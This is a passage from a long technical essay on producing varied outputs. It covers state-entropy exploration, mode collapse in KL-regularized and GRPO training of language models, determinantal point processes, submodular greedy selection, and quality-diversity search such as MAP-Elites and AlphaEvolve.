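Random actions need not lead to varied experiences. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor, 100 steps from the other. If it tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between forward and back, its actions have maximum entropy, but it takes about 10,000 steps on average to reach the far end. An agent that always walks forward has zero entropy in its actions and gets there in 100 steps.

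Elad Hazan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that agents should instead maximize the entropy of the states they visit. No fixed reward for each state can represent this goal, because the value of visiting one state depends on how often the agent visits the others. In each round, their method assigns the largest rewards to states that the existing policies rarely reach, trains a new policy on those rewards and adds it to a collection. At the start of a run, the agent picks one policy from the collection at random.

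Such a mixture can cover every state evenly on average while each run stays in one place. For example, if each run has an equal chance of using a policy that stays in room A or one that stays in room C, each room gets half the time on average, but no run includes both.

Mirco Mutti and colleagues (2022) studied agents that maximize the expected entropy of the states visited within a single run. Suppose an agent comes twice to a fork between two rooms. If it can't remember its first choice, its best option is to toss a coin each time, which takes it to both rooms in half of its runs. If it can remember, it takes the other branch on its second visit and sees both rooms every time, without any randomness. Mutti and colleagues proved that there is always a deterministic policy with memory that is optimal for a single run, while policies without memory can fall short. They also showed that finding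 the best policy with memory is computationally hard in general.

### Weak penalties and small differences in reward

Some proposed causes of mode collapse in language models lie in the training objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines the policy that perfect training would produce with a penalty for departing from a reference model. With a commonly used penalty weight of 0.001, an answer whose reward is just 0.1 higher than that of an initially equally likely alternative ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it therefore prevents collapse, but at these odds nobody would ever see the second answer.

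A stronger penalty helps keep answers likely if the reference model favors them. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two groups of answers receive rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model makes an answer from the lower-reward group about 6.7 times as likely as one from the higher-reward group. Perfect training would make them equally likely at a penalty weight of about 0.13. At 0.15, the lower-reward answer is still slightly more likely, while at 0.10, the higher-reward answer is about 1.8 times as likely. The weight therefore determines which answers dominate, and both may be common only within a narrow range of weights.

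When two correct answers have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the penalty weight. If the reference model gives one answer 15 times as often as the other, so does the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the reward of each good answer just enough to cancel the reference model's bias. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the rarer answer would receive an extra 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, and the two would become equally likely.

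In a test of the remedy, a small language model was rewarded for writing either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model learned to write only one number, usually 1, which the original model favored. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs, because perfect training would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training must have exaggerated it.

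The benefits were less clear on harder tasks. In open-ended chat, the original model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer, while two versions of the method gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. The method scored below the original model on a second measure, based on differences in meaning. In one drug-design task, it found an average of 6,834 promising molecules, up from 6,569, but no more broadly different structures. Giving every good answer the same probability can therefore increase the number of answers without making them less alike.

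### How training amplifies an early lead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, examine the path that training takes. They assume a policy that gives each answer a score zᵢ and a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ). They also assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps and uses exact averages instead of random samples. Each score then changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Their theorem follows by subtraction:

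d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

Multiplying by pᵢ gives common answers larger updates. If two answers are equally good and both beat the average, the more common one gains probability faster.

This argument depends on some rewards being unequal, although Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't. If all rewards are equal, every answer earns exactly the average, so every update under gradient flow is zero. The probabilities of two tied answers move apart only while some other answer earns a lower reward.

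They also describe the growth of the leader's advantage as exponential, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time, and that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Solving the equations shows that the first answer's share of all correct answers rises from 60% to 83% by the time the error rate has fallen to 1%, and to 97% once it has fallen to 0.01%. The imbalance keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the updates shrink as the errors disappear.

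The theorem applies only when the objective is expected reward alone. Adding an entropy term or a reference penalty gives the objective the exponential optimum instead, so the theorem doesn't prove that collapse is inevitable when training includes either. These terms can still fail to prevent collapse in practice if they are too weak.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training makes a single attempt more accurate but often lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a central paradox.

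Dymetman's May 2026 study explains part of the paradox. With these rewards, every policy that gives only correct answers scores exactly 1, whether it repeats one answer or varies among a thousand. A penalty for departing from the reference model breaks the tie. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. For example, if the reference gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the limit gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. If the weight is set to exactly zero, the tie returns.

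This result assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman argues, without claiming a proof, that real models often can't, and that weak penalties then push them towards a few correct answers that are easy to memorize. His example uses sequences of three symbols that count as correct if the first and last match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first when it chooses the last. As the penalty weakened, the model's variety fell from the equivalent of about 22 equally common sequences to about one, although the ideal distribution was equivalent to about seven.

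The objective only partly explains the collapse in that example. The model could have copied its first symbol twice and spread its probability over three correct sequences, which would have been just as accurate as repeating one sequence and incurred a smaller penalty. Gradient ascent did not find this better solution. Dymetman reports similar failures even for a model that can represent the ideal distribution, and found that starting from a solution obtained with a stronger penalty reduced them.

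Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, likewise take the filtered reference model as their target and attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches it. Ordinary reward training penalizes a model mainly for giving answers outside the target, and less for omitting answers inside it. Their method can put more weight on covering the whole target.

They trained a model to write proofs that the Lean proof checker could verify, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. GRPO, a standard algorithm that rewards each answer relative to others in the same group, greatly improved the first-attempt success rate, but the original model matched it when each had 16 attempts. On one problem they examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. This version of GRPO had no reference penalty, and adding a strong one preserved more variety. The new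 method, set to favor coverage, solved the most problems within 256 attempts, although its first attempts were less reliable than GRPO's.

GX-Chen and colleagues see the target itself as the problem, while Kruszewski and colleagues see it as sound. The two groups want different kinds of variety. The reference model's ratios are acceptable if the goal is to keep its range of proofs, but not if every good answer should be equally common.

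Some forms of training favor common answers even at their optimum. In self-distillation, a model that has seen a correct answer guides its own attempts. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that this can widen the gap in probability between equally correct answers, because the guide favors attempts that resemble the answer it has seen. In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with a reference penalty kept both, while self-distillation collapsed into one at every penalty strength they tried.

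*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for a given dataset rather than collapsed, and that further training on examples can correct either problem.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. Suppose 12 of 16 sampled answers are the same correct answer and the other four are a different correct answer. Each of the 12 then gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each of the four gets 1/0.25, or 4. Both groups total 16, so the more common answer no longer has an advantage.

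Under exact gradient flow, the probabilities converge to values proportional to the rewards. In the three-kinds example, this gives 37% As, 33% Bs and 30% Cs, the same mixture that 10 ln a + 9 ln b + 8 ln c produced. The mixtures match because the corrected updates are the ones that increase Σ rᵢ ln pᵢ. The method in effect replaces a linear objective with a concave one.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, aim for the same proportions. They build an object, such as a molecule, one step at a time. We can picture water flowing from the starting point through all the partly built objects to the finished ones:

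1. The amount of water that drains out at each finished object equals its reward.
2. At every partly built object, the inflow equals the outflow.
3. The network chooses each next step with a probability proportional to the water flowing that way.

If the network learns flows that satisfy these conditions, it produces each object with a probability proportional to its reward, however many routes lead there. An entropy bonus on whole routes favors objects that can be reached by more routes. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, 35 routes led to one outcome and seven to another that was equally good. Maximizing the entropy of routes would give the first outcome 83% of the probability, while a GFlowNet would give each outcome 50%. GRPO with an entropy term ended up choosing the first almost every time. Inverse probability scaling kept both outcomes common but used only a few of the routes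 to each.

The method also did well on problems with a known list of valid answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some data. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid answers that a trained language model produced:

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas | 10% | 61% |

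Their drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, the method found 1,478 promising molecules and the standard algorithm found one. But the same standard algorithm found more than 5,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, which allowed more attempts.

Proportional sampling requires rewards with a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every value in the three-kinds example would make the three shares almost equal, but would not change the linear or exponential optimum. Many mediocre options can also take most of the probability from a few good ones. If 1,000 further kinds were each worth 1, they would together get 97% of the probability. Raising every reward to the fifth power before sampling would cut their share to about 0.5% and give A, B and C the same proportions relative to each other as an elasticity of substitution of 5 does.

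### Whether random answers provide the variety people want

A person who asks a random policy one question gets one answer, so the randomness creates variety only across many questions or many people. Even then, repeated draws may produce little variety. At τ = 1 in the three-kinds example, two independent draws are of the same kind about half the time, and about 84% of pairs are either the same kind or an A and a B. A system that remembered its first answer could offer an A and a C every time.

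Randomness within each model also doesn't make the models differ from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) prompted 25 language models for a metaphor about time and sampled 50 answers from each. The answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If every model produces "river" 80% of the time and "weaver" 20%, sampling all 25 gives the same proportions as sampling one repeatedly. More entropy would help only if it led to other ideas.

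The effect of an entropy term depends on what the entropy measures. Training software usually calculates it for the next word or word fragment, so a model can score well by rephrasing one idea or producing noise. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that this measure failed to detect whether a model's attempts used different strategies or solved additional problems. They therefore built a task where several routes led to a goal through different categories, such as birds or fruits, which made the strategies easy to count. Rewarding attempts that used different categories from the rest of their group greatly increased the number of categories the model explored. That reward depends on the other attempts in the group, whereas an entropy bonus can be at its maximum even when each attempt is drawn independently.

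## Selecting a varied set: submodular functions and determinantal point processes

An entropy bonus shapes the distribution from which a model draws each answer. Someone who wants ten different answers has to choose a set, and what each answer adds depends on the other nine. The two main tools for this in computer science are submodular functions, which score sets in which similar items partly duplicate one another, and determinantal point processes, which draw varied sets at random.

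### Sensors in the same room

Suppose a smoke sensor detects 90% of the fires in its room, and sensors fail independently. A second sensor in the same room raises detection from 90% to 99%, while putting it in an unprotected room would raise detection there from 0% to 90%.

A function of sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. In symbols, if T includes everything in S, and x is in neither, then

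f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T).

This extends diminishing returns from quantities to sets. A submodular function is also monotone if adding an item never lowers the score, as with the sensors.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 items from 400, far too many to check. The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding the item that raises the score most, which takes fewer than 4,000 evaluations of the score.

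The greedy algorithm can miss the best set. Suppose a building has six rooms in a row and a budget for two cameras. One possible camera covers rooms 1 to 3, another covers rooms 4 to 6, and a third covers rooms 2 to 5. The algorithm starts with the third camera because it covers four rooms. Either of the others then adds only one room, for a total of five, although the first two cameras together cover all six.

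Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved that the loss is limited. If the function is monotone and submodular, and the empty set scores 0, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score, or about 63%. The proof compares the greedy set with the best set of k items:

1. At any stage, adding all k items of the best set to the current set would bring the score to at least the best score, because the function is monotone. Together, those items would therefore close the whole remaining gap.
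2. By submodularity, the gains from adding the k items separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap by itself.
3. The greedy algorithm adds the item with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
4. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score. This is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

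For two items the guarantee is 75%, and the cameras reached 83%. For ten items it is about 65%.

More computation can improve the guarantee. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied an algorithm that tries every possible first item and completes each set greedily. It always finds the best pair, and it raises the guarantee for ten items to about 69%. They proved that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations can guarantee more. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for sets of every size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

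The guarantee also improves when items overlap less. If no item can lose more than half of its stand-alone value to overlap, the guarantee rises to about 79%. If items don't overlap at all, the objective is additive and the greedy algorithm finds the best set.

### When adding an item can lower the score

Now suppose each ordinary sensor covers a different room, while a large one covers two rooms but jams every other sensor. The score is still submodular but no longer monotone. With room for 100 sensors, the greedy algorithm installs the large one first and its score stays at 2, although 100 ordinary sensors would score 100. The greedy algorithm's share of the best score shrinks further as the number of sensors allowed grows, so for such functions it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score.

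Picking at random from the k most promising items at each step helps. If scores are never negative, the algorithm then averages at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best score. In this example, it would start with the large sensor only 1% of the time.

Mild failures of monotonicity weaken the guarantee less. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) proves that if adding items never cuts a set's score below a fraction m of what it was, the ordinary greedy algorithm guarantees m times 63% of the best possible score, or about 57% when m is 0.9.

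### Which diversity measures are submodular

Covering rooms is a special case of Nehring and Puppe's attribute weights, with each room as an attribute of weight 1. Because each attribute counts only once and no weight is negative, every such measure is monotone and submodular. The branches of an evolutionary tree can be treated as attributes in the same way. Noah follows the greedy algorithm when he recalculates his list after each boarding. If every project costs the same, he achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain.

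The sum of the square roots of each kind's count is also submodular, if we treat every token as an item. Kreps's value for a menu under uncertain future tastes is submodular too, provided no option has negative value, because under each taste a new dish adds only the amount by which it beats the best dish already there. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, use a similar function to choose which of many possible answers a language model should learn from. They note that the 63% guarantee is useful only if their similarity scores capture the differences that matter. The theorem covers how well an algorithm maximizes a function, and a bad measure of diversity can meet its conditions.

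Several other measures of variety are not submodular. Weitzman's function fails because the point at 0 on the road added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The distance between the most dissimilar pair fails because C adds nothing to an empty set but 1 to a set containing A. Sums of pairwise distances fail because each new item brings a distance to every item already there, so it adds more to a larger set. These sums also have worse faults as objectives.

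### Probability as squared volume

A determinantal point process draws a set at random, favoring sets whose members are both good and different from one another. Physicists introduced these processes to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that can't share a state. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) describes the version that separates the quality of each item from the similarity between items.

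A determinantal point process can represent each item as an arrow whose length is the item's quality. The angle between two arrows is wider when the items are more different, and its cosine is their similarity. Two arrows span a parallelogram, and three span a slanted box. The probability of selecting a set is proportional to the square of the area or volume that its arrows span.

To calculate this, we fill a table L with the entries

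Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ × sᵢⱼ × qⱼ,

where q is quality and s is similarity. The squared volume for a set is the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to it. For two items, the determinant is qᵢ²qⱼ²(1 − sᵢⱼ²).

In the three-kinds example, let quality equal value. The arrows for A and B are 10 and 9 long and only 26 degrees apart, so they span an area of about 39. A and C are at right angles and span an area of 80, although C's arrow is shorter. If the process must choose exactly two kinds, the probabilities are as follows:

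| Pair | Squared values multiplied | 1 − s² | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8,100 | 0.19 | 1,539 | 11.7% |
| A, C | 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 48.8% |
| B, C | 5,184 | 1 | 5,184 | 39.5% |

C is the least valuable kind, yet 88% of the chosen pairs include it. If we set all similarities between different kinds to zero, A and B become the most likely pair, at 41%, and C appears in 59% of pairs. Similar items make each other less likely to be chosen, an effect called repulsion. Exact copies point in the same direction and span no area, so the process never chooses two of them together.

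The repulsion is so strong that any set with two As has a probability of zero, which makes the process unsuitable for dividing 100 units of resource among three kinds. It can select which kinds to include but not how much of each to make.

### The cost of sampling and of finding the best set

An exact sampler doesn't have to list every set. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of candidates, so ten times as many candidates take a thousand times as long. If each arrow has far fewer coordinates than there are candidates, a second method takes time proportional to the number of candidates.

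Finding the single most probable set of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The greedy algorithm is fast, but it guarantees only that the chosen set's determinant is within a factor of (k!)² of the best, where k is the number of items in the set. For ten items, that factor is about 13 trillion. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to the determinant itself, but it can apply to the determinant's logarithm, which is submodular, when the logarithm is also monotone.

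A prompt has far too many possible answers for either method to handle. *A Model of Diverse Sampling* therefore draws a pool of answers from a language model and selects ten of them. On grade-school mathematics, 68% of answers were correct with ordinary sampling, compared with 50% when the greedy version was set to favour diversity strongly. The chance that at least one of the ten was correct fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.5%. The selected answers were much more varied, but they didn't solve more problems. Selection is also limited to the answers in the pool, and on ambiguous database questions the pools contained at most 42% of the valid interpretations on average.

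### Training a model to give varied sets

Training can change what the model produces in the first place. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a model for the volume that its own answers span. The model typically writes four answers to each prompt, and a separate embedding model converts each into an arrow of length 1 whose direction represents its meaning. Apart from a penalty for departing from the reference model, the objective for k answers is

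Σ rᵢ + α ln det(S + I),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, α is the weight on diversity and S is the table of similarities. Adding I puts an extra 1 in each diagonal entry. Without it, near-copies would send the logarithm towards minus infinity and make training unstable.

Chen and colleagues trained small models to recommend a city to visit, then sampled each model 100 times. A model trained for reward alone produced Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. Rewarding average pairwise distance produced four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. Rewarding the determinant produced 11 cities. Seven of these appeared only once, so the effective number of order 2 rose less than the number of cities. It was 1.1 for reward alone, 2.6 with pairwise distance and 3.4 with the determinant.

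On grade-school mathematics, the determinant raised the chance that at least one of ten answers was correct from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed (76.8% and 76.3%). An entropy bonus did slightly better, at 92.6%. But on a test of following instructions, the entropy bonus lowered the average reward for one answer from 5.65 to 4.71, while the determinant raised it to 5.92. Unlike the entropy bonus, the determinant therefore worked reasonably well on both tasks.

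A bonus for a whole set can also cancel out during training, because GRPO rewards each answer relative to its group and every answer receives the same bonus. Chen and colleagues avoid this by crediting each answer with how much the diversity term would fall without it. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar credit for agents that carry out simulated household tasks. Users of the method choose what should vary, such as the types of action or the places the agent visits. When they chose types of action and used a determinant, the diversity score more than doubled and the success rate stayed at 91.6%, but when they chose places, success fell to 87.8%. On tasks with known alternative solutions, the method raised success by 7.5 percentage points when something in the environment changed.

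A reward can also favor variety without measuring similarity. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) has a model write three answers in one response, so that it can take the earlier ones into account. Each answer gets several scores, such as one for each test a program has to pass. For each of many random weightings of the tests, the method takes the weighted score of the best answer in the set. The set's reward is the average of these best scores. This is Kreps's formula for a flexible menu, with weightings in place of future tastes.

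Suppose one answer passes only the first of two tests and another passes only the second. Under each weighting of the tests, a set's score is that of its better answer. Averaged over the weightings, two copies of either answer score 0.5, while one of each scores 0.75.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The best of 30 answers scored 0.832 on average, compared with 0.728 for GRPO. A method that rewards the best of several answers under one fixed weighting reached 0.802, which suggests that much of the gain comes from judging a set by its best member. The method did worse than GRPO on programming problems when the model had only one attempt. It also had no overall advantage on a task where the separate scores nearly always agreed, because a single answer could do well under every weighting.

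### Set size, similarities and the weight on quality

Determinants compare sets of the same size well, but they are a poor guide to how large a set should be. If a determinantal process can choose any number of the three kinds, it includes all three 88% of the time. Dividing every value by 10 changes only the unit, yet the 88% falls to 2%, and the process chooses nothing 21% of the time. Fixing the size removes this dependence on units, but someone then has to decide how many items to choose.

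The determinant of the similarities alone gives the agent no reason to add another kind, since A scores 1 and so do A and C together. Chen and colleagues' extra 1s on the diagonal change this, but in the three-kinds example they favor B, the wrong kind. If the agent adds α ln det(S + I), calculated over the kinds present, to the linear total, it makes one B once α exceeds about 2.1, but one C only once α exceeds about 2.9. If 0.1 is added to the diagonal instead of 1, the agent never makes a B, but it makes a C only when α exceeds 21. A constant that Chen and colleagues introduced for stability therefore affects which kinds are worth having. In their tests, lowering it to 0.1 cut the average reward for following instructions from 6.56 to 3.44.

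Someone must also supply the similarities, and small changes to them matter. A and B would be a likelier pair than A and C if their similarity were below about 0.46. Some plausible judgments also don't fit the geometry. Suppose D, the pleasure of hearing the symphony during a long walk, has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C. Attribute weights can represent D, but no arrow can, because A and C are at right angles and no arrow can have a similarity above about 0.71 to both. The determinant for A, C and D would be negative, which is impossible for a probability.

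Finally, users have to decide how much weight to give quality relative to diversity. If we raise the values in the three-kinds example to a power before using them as qualities, A and B become the most likely pair once the power exceeds about 7. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies reward by diversity instead of adding them, because in a sum the quantity with the larger scale can dominate. But multiplying also fixes their relative weight, since it treats a 10% gain in either one as equally good. *A Model of Diverse Sampling* found that the best setting differed from task to task, so users need examples with known answers or a target level of diversity to choose it.

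## Quality-diversity search for many different good solutions

Methods for selecting a varied set start from a pool of candidates. When nobody has found good candidates yet, an algorithm has to search for them. A quality-diversity search returns an archive of the best solution it finds in each region of a space of possible behaviors, whereas an ordinary search returns only the best solution it finds overall. An engineer could use a quality-diversity search to find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight.

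### Novelty search and deceptive mazes

Quality-diversity search grew out of an algorithm that ignores quality. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can keep a search from reaching it. They call problems where this happens deceptive. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together, so a search that rewards only outward movement never escapes.

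Novelty search instead rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The user chooses the measurements that define a candidate's behavior, called descriptors, and a way to measure the distance between behaviors. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared. The algorithm randomly changes the most novel candidates to produce the next ones.

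Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, using a robot's final position as its descriptor. They compared it with a search that rewarded robots for ending up close to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The other search succeeded in only 3 because dead ends near the goal trapped it. It did no better than choosing candidates at random, which succeeded in 4.

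But novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could reach new positions by wandering into open space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-seeking search in 2.

### How MAP-Elites fills its archive

Novelty search has no reason to improve on a behavior it has already seen. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm that does, called MAP-Elites:

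1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight.
2. The user divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which together form a grid of cells.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions and puts each one in the cell that matches its descriptors, keeping only the best in each cell.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the solution there.
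5. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty, or the copy performs better than the solution already there, the algorithm stores the copy and discards any previous occupant.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time.

A new solution competes only with the one already in its cell. A slow, heavy robot therefore stays in the archive until the search finds a faster one of similar height and weight. Some cells may stay empty because no possible robot fits them.

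Descriptors can also spare the user from setting a weight on variety. In earlier work on soft robots, Clune and others wanted designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but their search rarely produced any. A bonus for using bone might have led to too much of it. With the amount of bone as a descriptor, MAP-Elites can show the best robot at every level of bone use without a bonus.

Keeping inferior solutions can even improve the best solution a search finds. In preliminary experiments with small neural networks that recognized patterns, MAP-Elites found a better top network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four networks in the archive, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid.

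### The quality-diversity score

Researchers often judge an archive by its quality-diversity score, the sum of the best performance in each cell, with empty cells counted as zero. *GAE* (2026) notes that the MAP-Elites replacement rule never lowers this score. That is true if no solution has negative performance, since putting a solution with performance −5 in an empty cell would lower the score by 5.

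The score is the sum of the values of the best solution in each cell. Improving one cell's best solution therefore raises the total by the same amount whatever the other cells contain, and another solution in that cell adds nothing unless it is better. In the three-kinds example, if A, B and C each have their own cell, one token of each scores 10 + 9 + 8 = 27, and the agent could leave the other 97 units of resource unused. 100 As score only 10. If A and B share a cell, one A and one C score 18, and adding a B doesn't change the score.

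This is an extreme case of concave value. Suppose n tokens are worth 10nˢ if they are of kind A, 9nˢ if B, and 8nˢ if C. Value is linear when s is 1 and follows the square root when s is 1/2. As s approaches zero, the first token of each kind provides almost all of that kind's value. In the limit, the total value is the quality-diversity score with one cell per kind.

To give the agent a use for its remaining units, we can add the score, multiplied by a weight w, to the linear total. With three separate cells, the agent makes one B once w exceeds 1/9 and also one C once w exceeds 1/4. As with Weitzman's function, it never makes a second token of either. But under Weitzman's function the agent added C first, because C is unlike A. Here it adds B first, because a grid gives full credit for filling a cell even when it is next to one already filled.

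An archive can be full and still contain many poor solutions. *Quality Diversity* (2016) compared 15 search methods in three mazes. It divided each robot's time in the maze into five parts and recorded which of four directions the robot faced most often in each, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal scored 1,000, so the highest possible total across all cells in the simplest maze was 1,024,000. In three of its 20 runs in that maze, MAP-Elites filled every cell but scored only between 421,000 and 791,000. Many of the stored robots had driven around inside a dead end in different ways.

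### A robot that recovers from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used an archive to help a six-legged robot walk after an injury. The six descriptors were the fractions of time each leg spent on the ground. Each descriptor could take five values, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and a simulation of the undamaged robot filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits.

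When the robot slowed down, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed in the archive. It then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and chose the next gait to try by balancing expected speed against what it might learn. It stopped once it measured a speed above 90% of the highest remaining prediction. Across four kinds of damage, this took a median of eight trials and about a minute. The table gives median speeds for the archive's gaits and for a standard hand-designed gait.

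| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait from the archive (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its usual length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot didn't need to diagnose its damage. The archive served the same purpose as Kreps's flexible menu, except that the uncertainty was about possible damage rather than future tastes.

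### Archives of computer programs

Several recent systems use similar archives to search for computer programs. A language model proposes changes to an existing program, and an automatic test scores the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

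AlphaEvolve draws on both MAP-Elites and "islands", which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind gave few details of AlphaEvolve's program database, but describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, combines the two ideas. Each island has its own grid, with descriptors such as a program's complexity and its difference from other programs. *RankEvolve* (2026) measures complexity by code length and difference by the number of edits separating a program from the others. It justifies the archive by arguing that the search would soon stall if it always modified the best program.

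Some of these archives are sparse. In one experiment, *ASI-Evolve* (2026) used five islands, each with a 10-by-10 grid, but stored at most 70 programs, so at least 430 of the 500 cells were empty.

### How much the archive contributes

Researchers can estimate an archive's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component of a system and measures the effect. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, found that their MAP-Elites archive was one of the main reasons their system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. Their system also did better than the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. But OpenEvolve has a MAP-Elites archive too, so having one can't by itself explain the lead over OpenEvolve.

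*Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) reports that removing islands and the selection of elite programs raised the error from 4.41% to 9.70% in one case. The test removed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Larger comparisons have been less favorable. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search methods on 12 combinations of a language model and a problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. They added OpenEvolve's components to it step by step, including a MAP-Elites archive that gave the model additional programs to learn from.

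Gupta and colleagues then repeatedly compared each method's best result from five runs with the best of five baseline runs. The complete OpenEvolve-style method won on most of the 12 combinations in 3% of these comparisons, the lowest figure for any method. A much simpler method, which modified a randomly chosen earlier program a fifth of the time and the best one otherwise, did so in 91%. Even this advantage wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. These experiments added the archive and the extra programs in the prompt together, so they are clearer evidence against the combination than against archives alone.

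Varying the search method itself worked better. Gupta and colleagues simulated starting 12 runs with randomly chosen methods, dropping the weakest at each quarter mark, and finishing only one. The computing budget was the same as for five full baseline runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the baseline.

How people set up a problem may matter more than either choice. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may account for some of these results. On one problem, where lower is better, existing methods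 had reduced the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482.

### Choosing, learning and judging descriptors

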